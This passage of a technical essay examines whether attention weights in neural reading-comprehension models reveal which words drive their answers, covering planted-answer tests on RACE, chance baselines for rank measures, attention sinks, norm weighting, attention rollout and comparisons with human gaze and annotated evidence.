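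There is also some doubt about how much these readers used the RACE passages. In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a Transformer pretrained on large amounts of general text, on only the answer options from RACE, without the passages or questions. It scored 41.9% on the middle-school exams and 45.3% on the high-school exams, or about 44% on the two together, which is the level of the five readers. (Random guessing gets 24.9%.) BERT is a stronger network, so this doesn't prove that the five readers got their scores in the same way, but an accuracy of 42 to 44% is no evidence that a reader used the passage. A reader that gains little from the passage also gets little training in where to attend.

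### Training on the hints

Parikh and colleagues then trained new copies of the readers on passages with the P9 hints. These copies scored 95.1% to 98.9% on test passages with the same hints, but only 27.0% to 29.5% on ordinary RACE questions, barely above guessing. Parikh and colleagues conclude that the readers can only learn patterns in their training data and show no understanding of language.

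The first of those results shows that all five designs can find an answer in a passage of over 300 words and match it to the right option when they are trained to do so. Their failure on the same hints after ordinary training therefore comes from what they learned from RACE rather than from a limit of their architecture.

The low scores on ordinary RACE are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that is able to read a passage may still learn a shortcut that makes reading unnecessary. Every P9 training passage has its answer in the same place, after the same phrase, and the training loss does not reward attention to the text in between. *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar collapse on SQuAD. When BiDAF was trained only on questions with answers in the first sentence of the passage, it reached an F1 score of 72.9 on test questions of that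 kind and 4.3 on all the others. When trained on an equally large random sample of SQuAD, it scored 70.5 on the full test set. A more informative experiment would mix hinted and ordinary passages in training, so that the shortcut works only some of the time.

### Two measures of output-layer attention

Accuracy cannot say where the attention went, so Parikh and colleagues also examined the weights, using P2 and P6. Their first measure compares the attention mass on the answer with its uniform share:

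mass on the answer > length of the answer / length of the passage

RACE passages average 321.9 words, questions 10.0 and options 5.3, according to Lai and colleagues. On a typical P2 passage the answer therefore needs only about 1.6% of the attention to pass, and on P6 about 35%. (Parikh and colleagues describe the condition in words as more attention on the answer than on all the remaining text, which is far stricter, but the formula is the one above.)

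Their other measure takes every stretch of the passage that is as long as the answer and ranks these stretches by attention mass. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the answer comes first, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.01 if it comes hundredth. The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of this value over all questions.

| Reader | P2: answer below its uniform share | P2: MRR | P6: answer below its uniform share | P6: MRR |
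|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated-Attention | 28.6% | 0.0089 | 56.1% | 0.289 |
| Stanford | 28.0% | 0.007 | 48.2% | 0.324 |
| Coattention | 65.1% | 0.09 | 51.4% | 0.388 |
| BiDAF | 27.2% | 0.005 | 42.9% | 0.21 |
| Mnemonic | 32.5% | 0.0124 | 50.1% | 0.32 |

Parikh and colleagues say that the answer gets less than its uniform share of attention in over 25% of P2 examples and over 50% of P6 examples. The P2 figure holds for every reader, but the P6 figure is too high for the Stanford reader and BiDAF, which are both below 50%, and for the average of the five readers, which is 49.8%. Parikh and colleagues find the P6 result especially damaging because a P6 passage contains no distracting text, and they take it to suggest that the modules "do not really learn to pay attention to relevant words".

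### What the uniform share can show

The P6 percentages cannot support that conclusion. A P6 passage consists of only the question and the answer. The attention weights on the two parts sum to 1, and so do their uniform shares. Whenever the answer falls below its share, the question therefore rises above its own, and vice versa. Parikh and colleagues also report how often the question falls below its share, and for each reader the two percentages sum to exactly 100. For the Gated-Attention Reader, they are 56.08 and 43.92.

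So "about half" means only that attention favoured the answer in about half of the examples and the question in the others. P6 has no irrelevant text, so even when the weights favour "because" over "she had already known", attention is still on relevant text. The contextual state at "because" may even carry some of the answer.

On P2, which has plenty of irrelevant text, the measure has a different weakness because it depends on how concentrated the attention is. Suppose a passage has 300 words, and one word gets a weight of 0.7 while the other 299 share the remaining 0.3, about 0.001 each. The uniform share is 0.0033 per word, so any five-word stretch without the heavy word falls short of its uniform share. At most five of the 296 five-word stretches contain the heavy word, so at least 98% fall short. An answer at a random position would nearly always fail the test, and a failure rate of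 28% would therefore be remarkably good for a reader with such focused attention.

An answer can also pass the test when many other parts of the passage get more attention. Suppose the first 100 of the 300 words get 0.001 each and the remaining 200 get about 0.0045 each. A five-word answer at the very end, with 0.0044 per word, passes because its mass is 0.022 and the uniform share is 0.017. But 195 other five-word stretches have slightly more mass, so its reciprocal rank is about 0.005.

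That is BiDAF's average on P2, and BiDAF's attention probably does look something like this. Its answers exceed their uniform share in 73% of the P2 examples. Since the overall MRR is 0.005, the mean reciprocal rank within those examples is at most 0.005/0.73, or about 0.007, which implies an average rank of 145 or worse. Every stretch that ranks above such an answer also exceeds the uniform share, so on average well over a hundred stretches do. That would be impossible if nearly all the weight were on a few words. BiDAF's output attention on these passages must be spread thinly over much of the text.

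The coattention network shows the opposite pattern. It fails the uniform-share test most often, at 65%, but has by far the highest MRR. Attention that is concentrated sometimes on the answer but more often elsewhere would explain both figures. The best reader therefore depends on the measure, and a high rate of answers below the uniform share does not by itself show poor localisation.

### What chance would give

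The ranking test has a clearer baseline. Suppose that the answer were just a random one of the n stretches. Whatever the weights look like, its rank is then equally likely to be any number from 1 to n, and the expected reciprocal rank is

(1/n)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) = Hₙ/n

where Hₙ is the sum in the brackets, known as the harmonic number. The same formula appears in PyKEEN's *InverseHarmonicMeanRank*, the documentation of a software package for ranking facts in databases.

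To get n, count the stretches. A text of N words has N − L + 1 stretches of length L. On P6, N is the question length plus the answer length, so n comes to the question length plus one, which averages 11. On P2, the original passage adds another 322 words, so n averages about 333. Then:

- on P6, H₁₁/11 = 3.02/11 = 0.27
- on P2, H₃₃₃/333 = 6.39/333 = 0.019

With 300 stretches the second figure would be 0.021, which is still about 0.02, so the exact length hardly matters. The P6 figure is a slight underestimate because question lengths vary and the formula rises steeply for short questions. For instance, if half the questions had 5 words and half had 15, chance would be 0.31.

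Against these baselines, the P6 scores of 0.21 to 0.39 range from below chance to above it. Scores rise from P2 to P6 almost entirely because there are fewer stretches to rank. Parikh and colleagues also attribute the rise to the shorter passages, but they don't compute what chance would give. In *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022) warn against comparing MRR across tasks with different numbers of candidates. They propose subtracting the chance value and dividing the result by 1 minus the chance value, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. On this scale, the coattention network scores 0.07 on P2 and 0.16 on P6, the Stanford reader −0.01 and 0.07, and BiDAF −0.01 and −0.09.

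On P2, four of the five readers score below chance. With about 4,900 questions, the sampling error of a chance score is about 0.001, so a score of 0.012, let alone 0.005, is too far below the chance score of 0.02 to be luck. Nearly half of the chance score comes from random stretches that land in the top ten, so these readers must place the answer there much less often than a random choice would. BiDAF's score is about what it would be if the answer never ranked in the top 100 and landed at random among the remaining places.

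Attention may plausibly avoid the answer because of its position. P2 always puts the answer at the very end, and if training left these readers with little weight on the last words of a passage, any text there would rank low, regardless of its content. A control could settle this, such as appending a wrong option in place of the answer or inserting the answer at random points in the passage, but Parikh and colleagues report neither. Their results show that output attention in four of these readers fails to single out an answer that appears verbatim in the passage, but not whether the same words would be weighted differently in the middle of the story.

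The coattention network's MRR of 0.09 is well above chance. It would get this score if it ranked the answer first in about 7% of cases and at random in the rest. Yet its accuracy rose by only 0.35 points on P2, so any success its attention had in locating the answer did little to help it answer correctly.

### The similarity and self-matching matrices

The four readers other than the Stanford reader also compute a similarity matrix between passage words and question words. On P2 and P6 the passage contains an exact copy of the question, so Parikh and colleagues expected that copy to stand out. For every stretch of the passage as long as the question, they computed the Frobenius norm of its rows in the matrix (the square root of the sum of the squared scores). They then ranked the stretches by this number, and did the same for stretches as long as the answer.

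| Reader | P2: MRR of question | P2: MRR of answer | P6: MRR of question | P6: MRR of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated-Attention | 0.041 | 0.06 | 0.561 | 0.363 |
| Coattention | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.492 |
| BiDAF | 0.024 | 0.058 | 0.503 | 0.497 |
| Mnemonic | 0.08 | 0.048 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Random stretch | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.27 |

The last row is again Hₙ/n for average lengths. The P2 scores for the question are considerably low given the exact match, as Parikh and colleagues note. But all eight P2 scores are above chance, by factors of roughly 1.2 to 4.7, so this module responds to the planted text more than the output layer does. In three of the four readers, the answer scores higher than the question, which Parikh and colleagues see as a further reason to doubt the module. It could equally be a good sign, since the reader's task is to find the answer.

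The norm is also a poor measure of attention. Squaring removes the sign, so strong mismatches count as much as strong matches. A passage word with scores of −3 and −3 against two question words has a norm of 4.2, while a word with scores of 3 and 0 has a norm of 3. But a softmax over the passage would give the second word almost all the weight. In BiDAF, the norm also includes the part of each score that cancels in the softmax over the question. So a low rank doesn't show that the attention weights missed the copied question.

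The self-matching module of the Mnemonic Reader did much better. Parikh and colleagues tested it on P9, where the opening hint and the closing hint belong together. They took the part of the self-matching matrix that links the first sentence to the rest of the passage and ranked stretches as long as the last sentence by the norm of their scores. The last sentence had an MRR of 0.496, where chance is again about 0.02. A score of 0.496 could mean that the last sentence came first in almost half of the passages, or that it nearly always came second. Either way, the module connects two hints more than 300 words apart, and Parikh and colleagues accept that it serves its purpose.

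The task was easy, though, because matching repeated words is enough to link the two hints. They share the words "The answer to", the whole question and "is", which are about 14 of the 19 words in an average closing sentence. The test doesn't require the module to connect "at the end of the passage" with the answer. The module found the right sentence, but the Mnemonic Reader as a whole made no apparent use of it, since its accuracy was 42.1% on P9 and 42.0% on ordinary RACE.

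### Is appended text a fair test?

One objection is that these passages look nothing like the ones in training, since a RACE story doesn't end with an exam question and its solution. Lai and colleagues found that only 15.8% of RACE questions match a stretch of the passage exactly. The wrong options can be the ones that repeat the passage's words, as in Alice's case. Training on such material does little to teach a model to attend to copies of the question or the answer. Low attention to the planted text might therefore result from the unfamiliar input and be weak evidence of how the modules behave on normal passages.

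Parikh and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that people would find these versions very easy even though they have never trained on them either. They assume this without testing it for most of the edits, but it is hard to doubt. They did test people on a version in which the wrong options came from other questions, and people got 86.4% of 500 questions right without seeing the passage. The five neural readers scored between 37.9% and 43.6% on this version with the passage, no better than on the original.

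The comparison with people is fair if the claim is that these readers don't understand language in any general sense, since a reader that understood the text would cope with an odd ending. The comparison is much weaker evidence about attention modules, because a module can work well on the passages it has learned from and fail on strange ones, whether or not people cope with them.

Some of the other results are better evidence against the objection. P3 replaces the bare question and answer with a normal English statement, and the accuracies are almost the same as on P2, so clumsy wording isn't the cause. P5 only removes the sentences that annotators considered unnecessary, so all the remaining text comes from the original passage. On a sample of 500 questions, accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +3.9 points, with a sampling error of about 2 points on each score. The readers gained little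 even though people had already done the selecting that attention is supposed to do. Parikh and colleagues also trained the readers on high-school exams alone and tested them on the middle-school exams, which are easier for students and contain no edits. All five scored 1 to 5 points lower there than on high-school questions.

Nor do readers always ignore text at the end of a passage. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, appended misleading sentences to SQuAD paragraphs. After a paragraph on Super Bowl quarterbacks, for example, one such sentence gives the jersey number of an invented player, in words close to those of the question. When they appended a sentence without first checking which one would do the most damage, BiDAF's F1 score fell from 75.5 to 45.7 and the Mnemonic Reader's from 78.5 to 56.0. People dropped only from 92.6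 to 89.2. (The Mnemonic Reader held up better than most, and Jia and Liang suspect that self-matching helped it gather evidence for the correct answer.)

These are two of the designs that barely reacted to planted answers on RACE. SQuAD readers learn from the marked positions of answers, and SQuAD questions often share words with the sentence that answers them, so these readers are highly sensitive to an appended sentence that repeats many of the question's words. Training on RACE doesn't necessarily remove this sensitivity. Si and colleagues trained BERT on RACE normally, then appended the question and the wrong options to each test passage, with their words scrambled. Accuracy fell from 75.6% to 41.0% on the middle-school exams and from 64.7% to 34.5% on the high-school exams.

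Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't explain well why the five readers gave the planted answer so little attention. More likely, they had learned to use RACE passages only weakly, as their low accuracy suggests. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* reports that by 2022 a pretrained Transformer called DeBERTa scored 86.8% on RACE. That is about twice the score of any of the five. Because they got most questions wrong, we can't infer from their weak attention to a planted answer what attention does in a reader that gets most questions right.

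### Planting words that the model has to use

A later experiment avoids both problems by making the planted words indispensable. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) randomly labelled 12,000 beer reviews positive or negative, so that nothing in the original text could predict the label. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. They used these reviews to train a recurrent network with output-layer attention. The network classifies texts and takes no question, but its attention otherwise works much as it does in the Stanford reader.

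The network labelled over 97% of the test reviews correctly, where guessing would get about half. It must therefore have used the articles, which were familiar to it because it trained on edited reviews. The articles make up 7.9% of the words and got 8.6% of the attention. Their average over eleven training runs was 10.3%, still close to the 7.9% they would get if attention were spread evenly.

Zhou and colleagues then added decoys. In one version, only the articles in the first half of a review matched the label, while those in the second half were all "a" or all "the" at random. In one run the network put almost all its attention on the informative articles, but that run was an exception. Over eleven runs, the informative articles averaged 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. With the halves swapped, the informative articles got 12.0% and the decoys 12.6%. Accuracy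 exceeded 97% in every run.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object that tests of this kind assume a model learns to use all the planted features and nothing else. Nothing guarantees this, and they avoid the assumption by setting a network's weights by hand. The objection applies fully to the RACE readers, whose accuracy hardly changed when the answer appeared. It is weaker against the beer reviews, where random labels rule out any other clue. A network might still use only one article per review, since one is enough to reveal the label, but that article could not have received more attention than all the articles together, which received 8.6% on average in the first experiment. The other 91.4% went to words that, on their own, had no connection with the label.

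## How an answer can depend on words that get little attention

The articles in the beer reviews got very little attention, so their information must have reached the output another way, most likely through the encoder. In "the beer", the encoder's state at "beer" can already include the fact that the previous word was "the" before the attention module assigns any weights. This is one of several places in the model where a word's influence on the output can come to differ from its attention weight.

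### Contextual states

Suppose that a reader of "Mary met John in Paris" gives "in" a weight of 0.8 and "Paris" a weight of 0.1. Suppose also that 60% of the state at "in" comes from "Paris", and 70% of the state at "Paris" does. Then "Paris" supplies 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.55 of the weighted sum, although an attention map would show it as faint. (Real encoders don't mix words in such neat proportions, and an encoder that handles each word separately doesn't mix them at all.)

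Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). They computed how strongly a small change in each input token would change each state, and converted the results to shares. The median share of a state's own token was 30.6% after the first of BERT's twelve layers, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

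The states still carried information about their own words, however. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is about six times an equal share, and a simple trained mapping could recover 93% of the input tokens from the last layer's states. Most of the added context came from nearby words, though distant words contributed more in later layers. A high weight in BERT is therefore better evidence about a group of neighbouring words than about a single word.

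According to Bastings and Filippova, Mohankumar and colleagues tried to reduce this mixing. They noticed that the states of recurrent networks were very similar to one another, so they trained networks to keep the states distinct. Erasing the states with high weights then changed the network's decision more easily. This training makes the weights more informative, but only in the retrained network.

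### Long and short vectors

A word's contribution to the weighted sum is its weight times its vector, so a word with a small weight can still contribute a lot if its vector is long. For example, a word with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 makes a contribution of length 0.09. A word with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 makes a contribution of length 0.5, which is more than five times as large.

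Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring contributions by

‖αᵢ f(xᵢ)‖,

where f(xᵢ) is the vector that an attention head makes from the state xᵢ before weighting it, and the bars stand for length. They applied this to BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. BERT puts a separator token after each paragraph, and earlier work had found that this token gets a great deal of attention. By the new measure it contributed little, because its vector tended to be short where its weight was high. The rank correlation between the two was −0.69.

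For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average. Even in the head with the most variation, the longest vector was only 13 times as long as the shortest, whereas the example above needs a factor of 50. This correction, known as norm weighting, therefore affects separators and punctuation most. Among content words, it will more often adjust the ranking than overturn it. It does show that frequent words have shorter vectors in BERT, which can't be seen from the weights alone.

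Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on a German-to-English translation network, where they could compare it with word pairings made by people. In the best layer, pairing words by weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and pairing them by contribution gave 25.0%. For both figures, they matched the attention to the English word the network had just received as input. When they matched it to the word the network was about to produce, the error rates rose to 47.7% and 41.4%. Shifting the match by one word therefore raised the error rate more than ignoring vector length did.

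Norm weighting corrects the error of treating all vectors as equally long. But it still attributes a vector's whole contribution to that vector's position, including any information that came from neighbouring positions. It also leaves out direction, so two long contributions can cancel each other, and a long vector may carry nothing that later layers use to choose the answer.

A related problem is that different weights can produce the same weighted sum. In the first worked example of "Mary met John in Paris", the states of "met", "in" and "Paris" were (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), and "in" had a weight of 0.111. Moving a third of that weight to "Paris" and two thirds to "met" leaves "in" with no weight but doesn't change the sum, so the parts of the model after the attention module receive the same input.

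Brunner and colleagues proved that this freedom exists in general when a text has more tokens than a head's vectors have entries (64 in BERT), apart from a margin of one or two. Their remedy, effective attention, subtracts the part of the weights that cannot affect the head's output. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak on the separator. The corrected weights can be negative, so they can't be read as shares, and they are no better than the raw weights for telling which words' information a state contains.

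### Attention sinks

The separator is an attention sink, a position that receives much attention but contributes little content. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require both properties in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of over 200 studies, so a high weight alone doesn't make a position a sink. In language models that write from left to right, the usual sink is the first token, often a marker for the start of the text.

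In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of the heads in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave this marker an average weight of at least 0.8. In the 405-billion-parameter model, 78% of the heads did.

The common explanation comes from Xiao and colleagues, who coined the term. As *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises it, the softmax has to distribute the full weight even when nothing in the text matches, and an early token that every later position can see is a convenient place to put that weight. If that token also has a short vector, the head's output is close to zero. Barbero and colleagues found a head in the model Gemma 7B that works like a switch, attending sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start marker. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest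 vector and the marker the shortest.

They also argue that sinks are useful because they keep many layers of attention from blending the states until they are hard to tell apart. When they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma's other states if they had removed the start marker. Small models they trained on longer stretches of text formed more sinks, and those trained on stretches of 128 tokens formed almost none.

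Deleting a sink can harm a model even though the sink lacks content. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the start marker always in first place. Removing the marker afterwards raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56, probably because the weight then falls on ordinary words, whose longer vectors add a lot of unwanted content to the states.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects in Transformers that process images. It describes two kinds of sink that look the same on an attention map. Replacing the first kind's vector with zeros changed the final states very little, while blocking attention to it disrupted them. The second kind had vectors of ordinary length and added the same information to many positions at once, and removing that contribution did matter.

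This limits the simplest correction, which is to leave out the sink and rescale the other weights to sum to 1. Suppose a head gives the start marker a weight of 0.8 and a five-word answer a total of 0.02, in a passage of 300 words. The answer's uniform share is 0.017, so it seems barely favoured. After rescaling, its attention mass is 0.1, or six times the uniform share. Rescaling compares the words more fairly, but it makes a mostly inactive head seem active, because the head passes on only a fifth of what the rescaled weights suggest. If the sink is one of those that distribute information, leaving it out also discards content.

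Other researchers change the attention module so that it needs no sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Miller to add a constant to the softmax denominator. With a constant of 1, this gives

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (1 + exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ)).

If five words all score −3, the ordinary softmax gives each of them a weight of 0.2. Adding 1 to the denominator reduces each weight to 0.04, so the weights total 0.2 instead of 1.

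*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) instead multiplies each head's output by a trained gate, which can bring it close to zero when the output isn't useful. Models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens had no sink. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) report in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion parameters. They could not reproduce the effect in models of about a million parameters, so it may depend on scale. In image models, Fesser and colleagues found that gating removed the sinks that have no effect, but it increased the kind that distributes information.

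A gated attention head can put all its weight on the answer and then multiply the result by nearly zero. So although a gated model's attention maps may be cleaner, they aren't necessarily better guides to influence, and anyone who interprets the weights has to check the gate too.

### Position bias

A word's position in the text can also affect how much attention it gets. Part of this bias is built into models that generate text from left to right, because each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. If each of five tokens spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to, the first token gets all of its own attention, half of the second token's, a third of the third's and so on, which averages 0.46. The last token averages 0.04, and the difference is due to position alone.

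Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, recommend adjusting for how many tokens each position can attend to. This corrects the built-in imbalance but not any preference the model has learned, such as BiDAF's preference for first sentences after training on data where the answer was always in the first sentence. Comparing the weights with those for an uninformative question can reveal both kinds of bias.

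Position bias differs from the other problems because the weight may well reflect influence. A model that gives the opening of a passage too much weight probably does rely on it too much. But the weights don't show that the opening matched the question, or that a low-weight word near the end did not.

Removing attention sinks may not remove a model's bias toward recalling facts from late in a text. Rizwan and colleagues measured how much better a model recalls a fact from the last quarter of a text than from the first. In their four models, this gap and the attention weight on the first token changed independently. The models were tiny, but the result is a reason to measure the two separately.

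### Routes around attention

Some information reaches the output without being weighted by attention. For example, BiDAF's later layers get a direct copy of every passage state. In a Transformer, the residual connection adds each state to the output of the attention heads, so a word keeps its own content even if no head attends to it.

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) calculated how much of a BERT state's update comes from other tokens. The result depends heavily on what the calculation includes.

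| Included in the calculation | Average share from other tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% |
| The above and the residual connection | 22.3% |
| The above and layer normalisation, which rescales the result | 18.8% |

After each layer, about four fifths of a token's state is carried over from its previous state. Someone who looked only at the weights would think that the layer replaces nearly all of it with context.

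This seems hard to reconcile with the 30.6% that Brunner and colleagues found for a token's own share after a single layer. Part of the gap arises because they added up the lengths of all the separate contributions from other tokens, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues took the length of the combined contribution, in which opposing vectors cancel. Brunner and colleagues also measured sensitivity to small changes, while Kobayashi and colleagues measured the size of vectors and left out the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer. Even a small share of mixing adds up over twelve layers. If each layer kept 81% of the previous state and none of the lost content returned, about 8% of the original would remain at the end, not far from the 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues measured.

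The question vector can be a bypass too. Weissenborn (2016), in *Separating Answers from Queries for Neural Reading Comprehension*, built a cloze reader that searches the passage several times. In each round it compares the question vector with the text around every candidate answer and turns the scores into attention weights. It adds the weighted sum of the candidates' vectors to a running answer vector, then updates the question vector for the next round. The answer vector doesn't start from zero, however. It starts from a₀, a transformed copy of the original question vector. With four rounds, the final score of a candidate with vector c is

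c · a₀ + γ₁(c · y₁) + … + γ₄(c · y₄),

where yₜ is what the reader retrieved in round t and γₜ is a gate. The weights affect only the terms after the first.

Weissenborn found an example in the Children's Book Test, where the reader has to restore a name missing from the last sentence of a book passage. The reader put high weights on several words in different rounds but never on the correct answer, and still answered correctly. Weissenborn considered two explanations. The reader might have learned that general words such as "people" and "sea" are poor answers in this dataset, or the question vector might have favoured the right name. To test the second, Weissenborn set the gate on a₀ to zero, which removes the question vector from the answer. The prediction changed to "people", as the attention weights would suggest.

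Invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the right name gets 2.0 from the question and nothing from the retrieved words, while "people" gets 0.5 from the question and 1.2 from the retrieved words. The name wins by 2.0 to 1.7, but without the question term it loses by 0 to 1.2. The test also suggests that the first explanation is incomplete, since "people" won once the question vector was removed.

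The result shows that the answer depended on the question vector, and that this dependence was not visible in the attention weights. The reader may still have used the passage. Its recurrent encoder processes the passage and the question as one text, so the question vector may contain passage content, perhaps even the missing name.

This is one example, and Weissenborn doesn't count others like it. In 64% of 1,000 sampled CNN questions, the reader retrieved the correct answer in the first round and kept it to the end, so its weights were often a good guide. The bypass should also matter less on CNN, where entity markers replace the names.

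### Attention rollout and flow

In a Transformer, the attention weights of the lower layers are themselves a record of the mixing. Abnar and Zuidema use them to trace the top layer's attention back to the input. They average the heads in each layer to get a table of weights W, and allow for the residual connection by computing

A = 0.5W + 0.5I,

where I is the identity matrix, which passes each state on unchanged. Attention rollout then multiplies these matrices across all the layers. The result for an input token is a sum over every path that leads to it, and each path counts for the product of its weights.

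Take two layers and a special token at the top that gives "in" 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1. In the layer below, "in" gives "Paris" 0.8 and itself 0.2, while "Paris" attends only to itself. After the residual adjustment, the path through "in" to "Paris" is worth 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18, and the direct path is worth 0.05. "Paris" gets 0.23 in total and "in" gets 0.27. A ratio of nine to one in the top layer has become nearly even. (The special token keeps the remaining 0.5.)

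Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats the weights as pipe capacities. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and an input token's score is the most that all the paths to it can carry together. In the example, "in" and "Paris" both score 0.45.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer Transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should agree with "key". They blanked out one word at a time, measured the effect on the prediction, and compared this with the attention scores. At the top layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for the raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. For a pretrained model that classifies film reviews, they used a gradient measure instead of blanking, and the correlations were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. The large improvement in the first model may not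 carry over to bigger models and other tasks.

Rollout and flow both correct the assumption that a state contains only its own word, and they partly account for the residual connection. But their equal split between attention and the residual connection is a guess, and Kobayashi and colleagues' figures suggest it is a poor one for BERT. With 0.19 for attention and 0.81 for the residual connection, the example's "in" would get 0.145 and "Paris" 0.045, again a ratio of about three to one. Both methods also ignore vector lengths, so they count weight on a sink in full even when the sink contributes little.

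Rollout also does not depend on the output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that it gives the same scores whichever class one wants to explain. If a model were choosing among four answers, rollout would therefore produce the same map for all four. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly limits its claims to what passes through attention, not how the states actually change.

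*AtMan (2023)* compared rollout on a text-generating model with a method that alters the attention and measures the effect on the output. On SQuAD, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1 out of 100, against 73.7 for the other method. Rollout was not designed for such models and had to be adapted for the comparison. Flow required too much computation to run, since the computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

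## Attention compared with eye movements and with evidence that people mark

Ordinary passages contain no planted answer, and many questions depend on text other than the answer itself. To judge where attention falls in such passages, researchers have compared it with how long readers look at each word and with the text that annotators mark as evidence.

### What the two standards measure

An eye tracker records where a person's gaze rests and for how long. A word's reading time is the total time spent on it, including later returns. Dividing each word's reading time by the total for the passage gives shares that sum to 1, like attention weights.

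A long look can have several causes. *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* treats eye movements as a trade-off between comprehension and effort, in which some looks help the reader recognise a word and others help piece together a sentence or the whole text. A word's relevance to a question can affect how long people look at it only if they have the question in mind. Malmaud, Levy and Berzak (2020), in *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension*, recorded 269 people reading paragraphs from Guardian articles in which annotators had marked the span needed for the answer. People who had seen the question first looked longer at words inside the span than outside it. Those who hadn't seen it spent slightly less time on words inside the span.

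People who mark evidence make a deliberate judgement, usually with the answer in front of them. The annotators of ExpMRC skipped questions about a passage's title or main idea, for which no single stretch of text is the evidence. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), whose *ERASER* benchmark combines seven datasets with such markings, point out that marked text can be sufficient for an answer without including all the text that supports it. Annotators also differ in what they mark. Their markings overlapped with an F1 of 0.75 on MultiRC, whose questions depend on several sentences, and 0.62 on BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages.

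Neither eye movements nor the evidence people mark contains information about the model. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) removed the marked text from the inputs of RoBERTa, a Transformer similar to BERT, on six datasets. The probability of its original prediction fell by only 0.3 to 0.5 on average. In one case, an annotator had marked one insult in an abusive comment and missed another, and removing the marked one changed the probability by 0.001. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) reports even weaker effects for text that people marked in medical reports. A model can evidently rely on text that no annotator marked, or attend to the marked text without using it, as in the fish-oil example. If attention weights agree with eye movements or marked text, that is therefore evidence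 only that they locate the answer.

### Gaze and accuracy on film plots

Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, asked whether models with more human-like attention answer questions better. They used MovieQA, a dataset of five-option questions about film plots, and recorded the gaze of 23 native English speakers reading 32 plots of about 200 to 250 words each. They compared three kinds of model, with nine trained models of each kind: an LSTM, which is a recurrent network; a CNN, which combines neighbouring words through a sliding window; and XLNet, a pretrained Transformer.

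Their measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = sum of H(x) · log(H(x) / M(x)) over all words x,

where H(x) is a word's share of the human gaze and M(x) its share of the model's attention. It is 0 when the two match everywhere. Suppose that three words get 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 of the gaze. A model with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a divergence of 0.02, while one with 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 has a divergence of 0.51. The measure mainly penalises a model for neglecting words that people looked at.

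For each plot, Sood and colleagues counted how many of the nine models answered correctly and correlated this number with the divergence. A negative correlation means models did better on plots where their attention was closer to human gaze.

| Reader | Accuracy on MovieQA | Correlation of divergence with number correct |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.37% | −0.73 |
| CNN | 82.58% | −0.72 |
| XLNet | 91.00% | −0.16 (not significant) |

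The LSTM's attention was also significantly closer to human gaze than XLNet's, although XLNet was more accurate. Sood and colleagues conclude that similarity to human attention does not guarantee the best performance.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The 32 plots came from two extremes, 16 on which most of the LSTM and CNN models had failed and 16 on which most had succeeded, and this kind of selection tends to inflate a correlation. Eighteen participants read the hard plots and five others read the easy ones, so some of the difference in gaze may be a difference between people. Difficulty could also produce the correlation without any benefit from human-like attention. If a question repeats the words of one sentence, people and networks will probably both attend to that sentence and answer the question easily.

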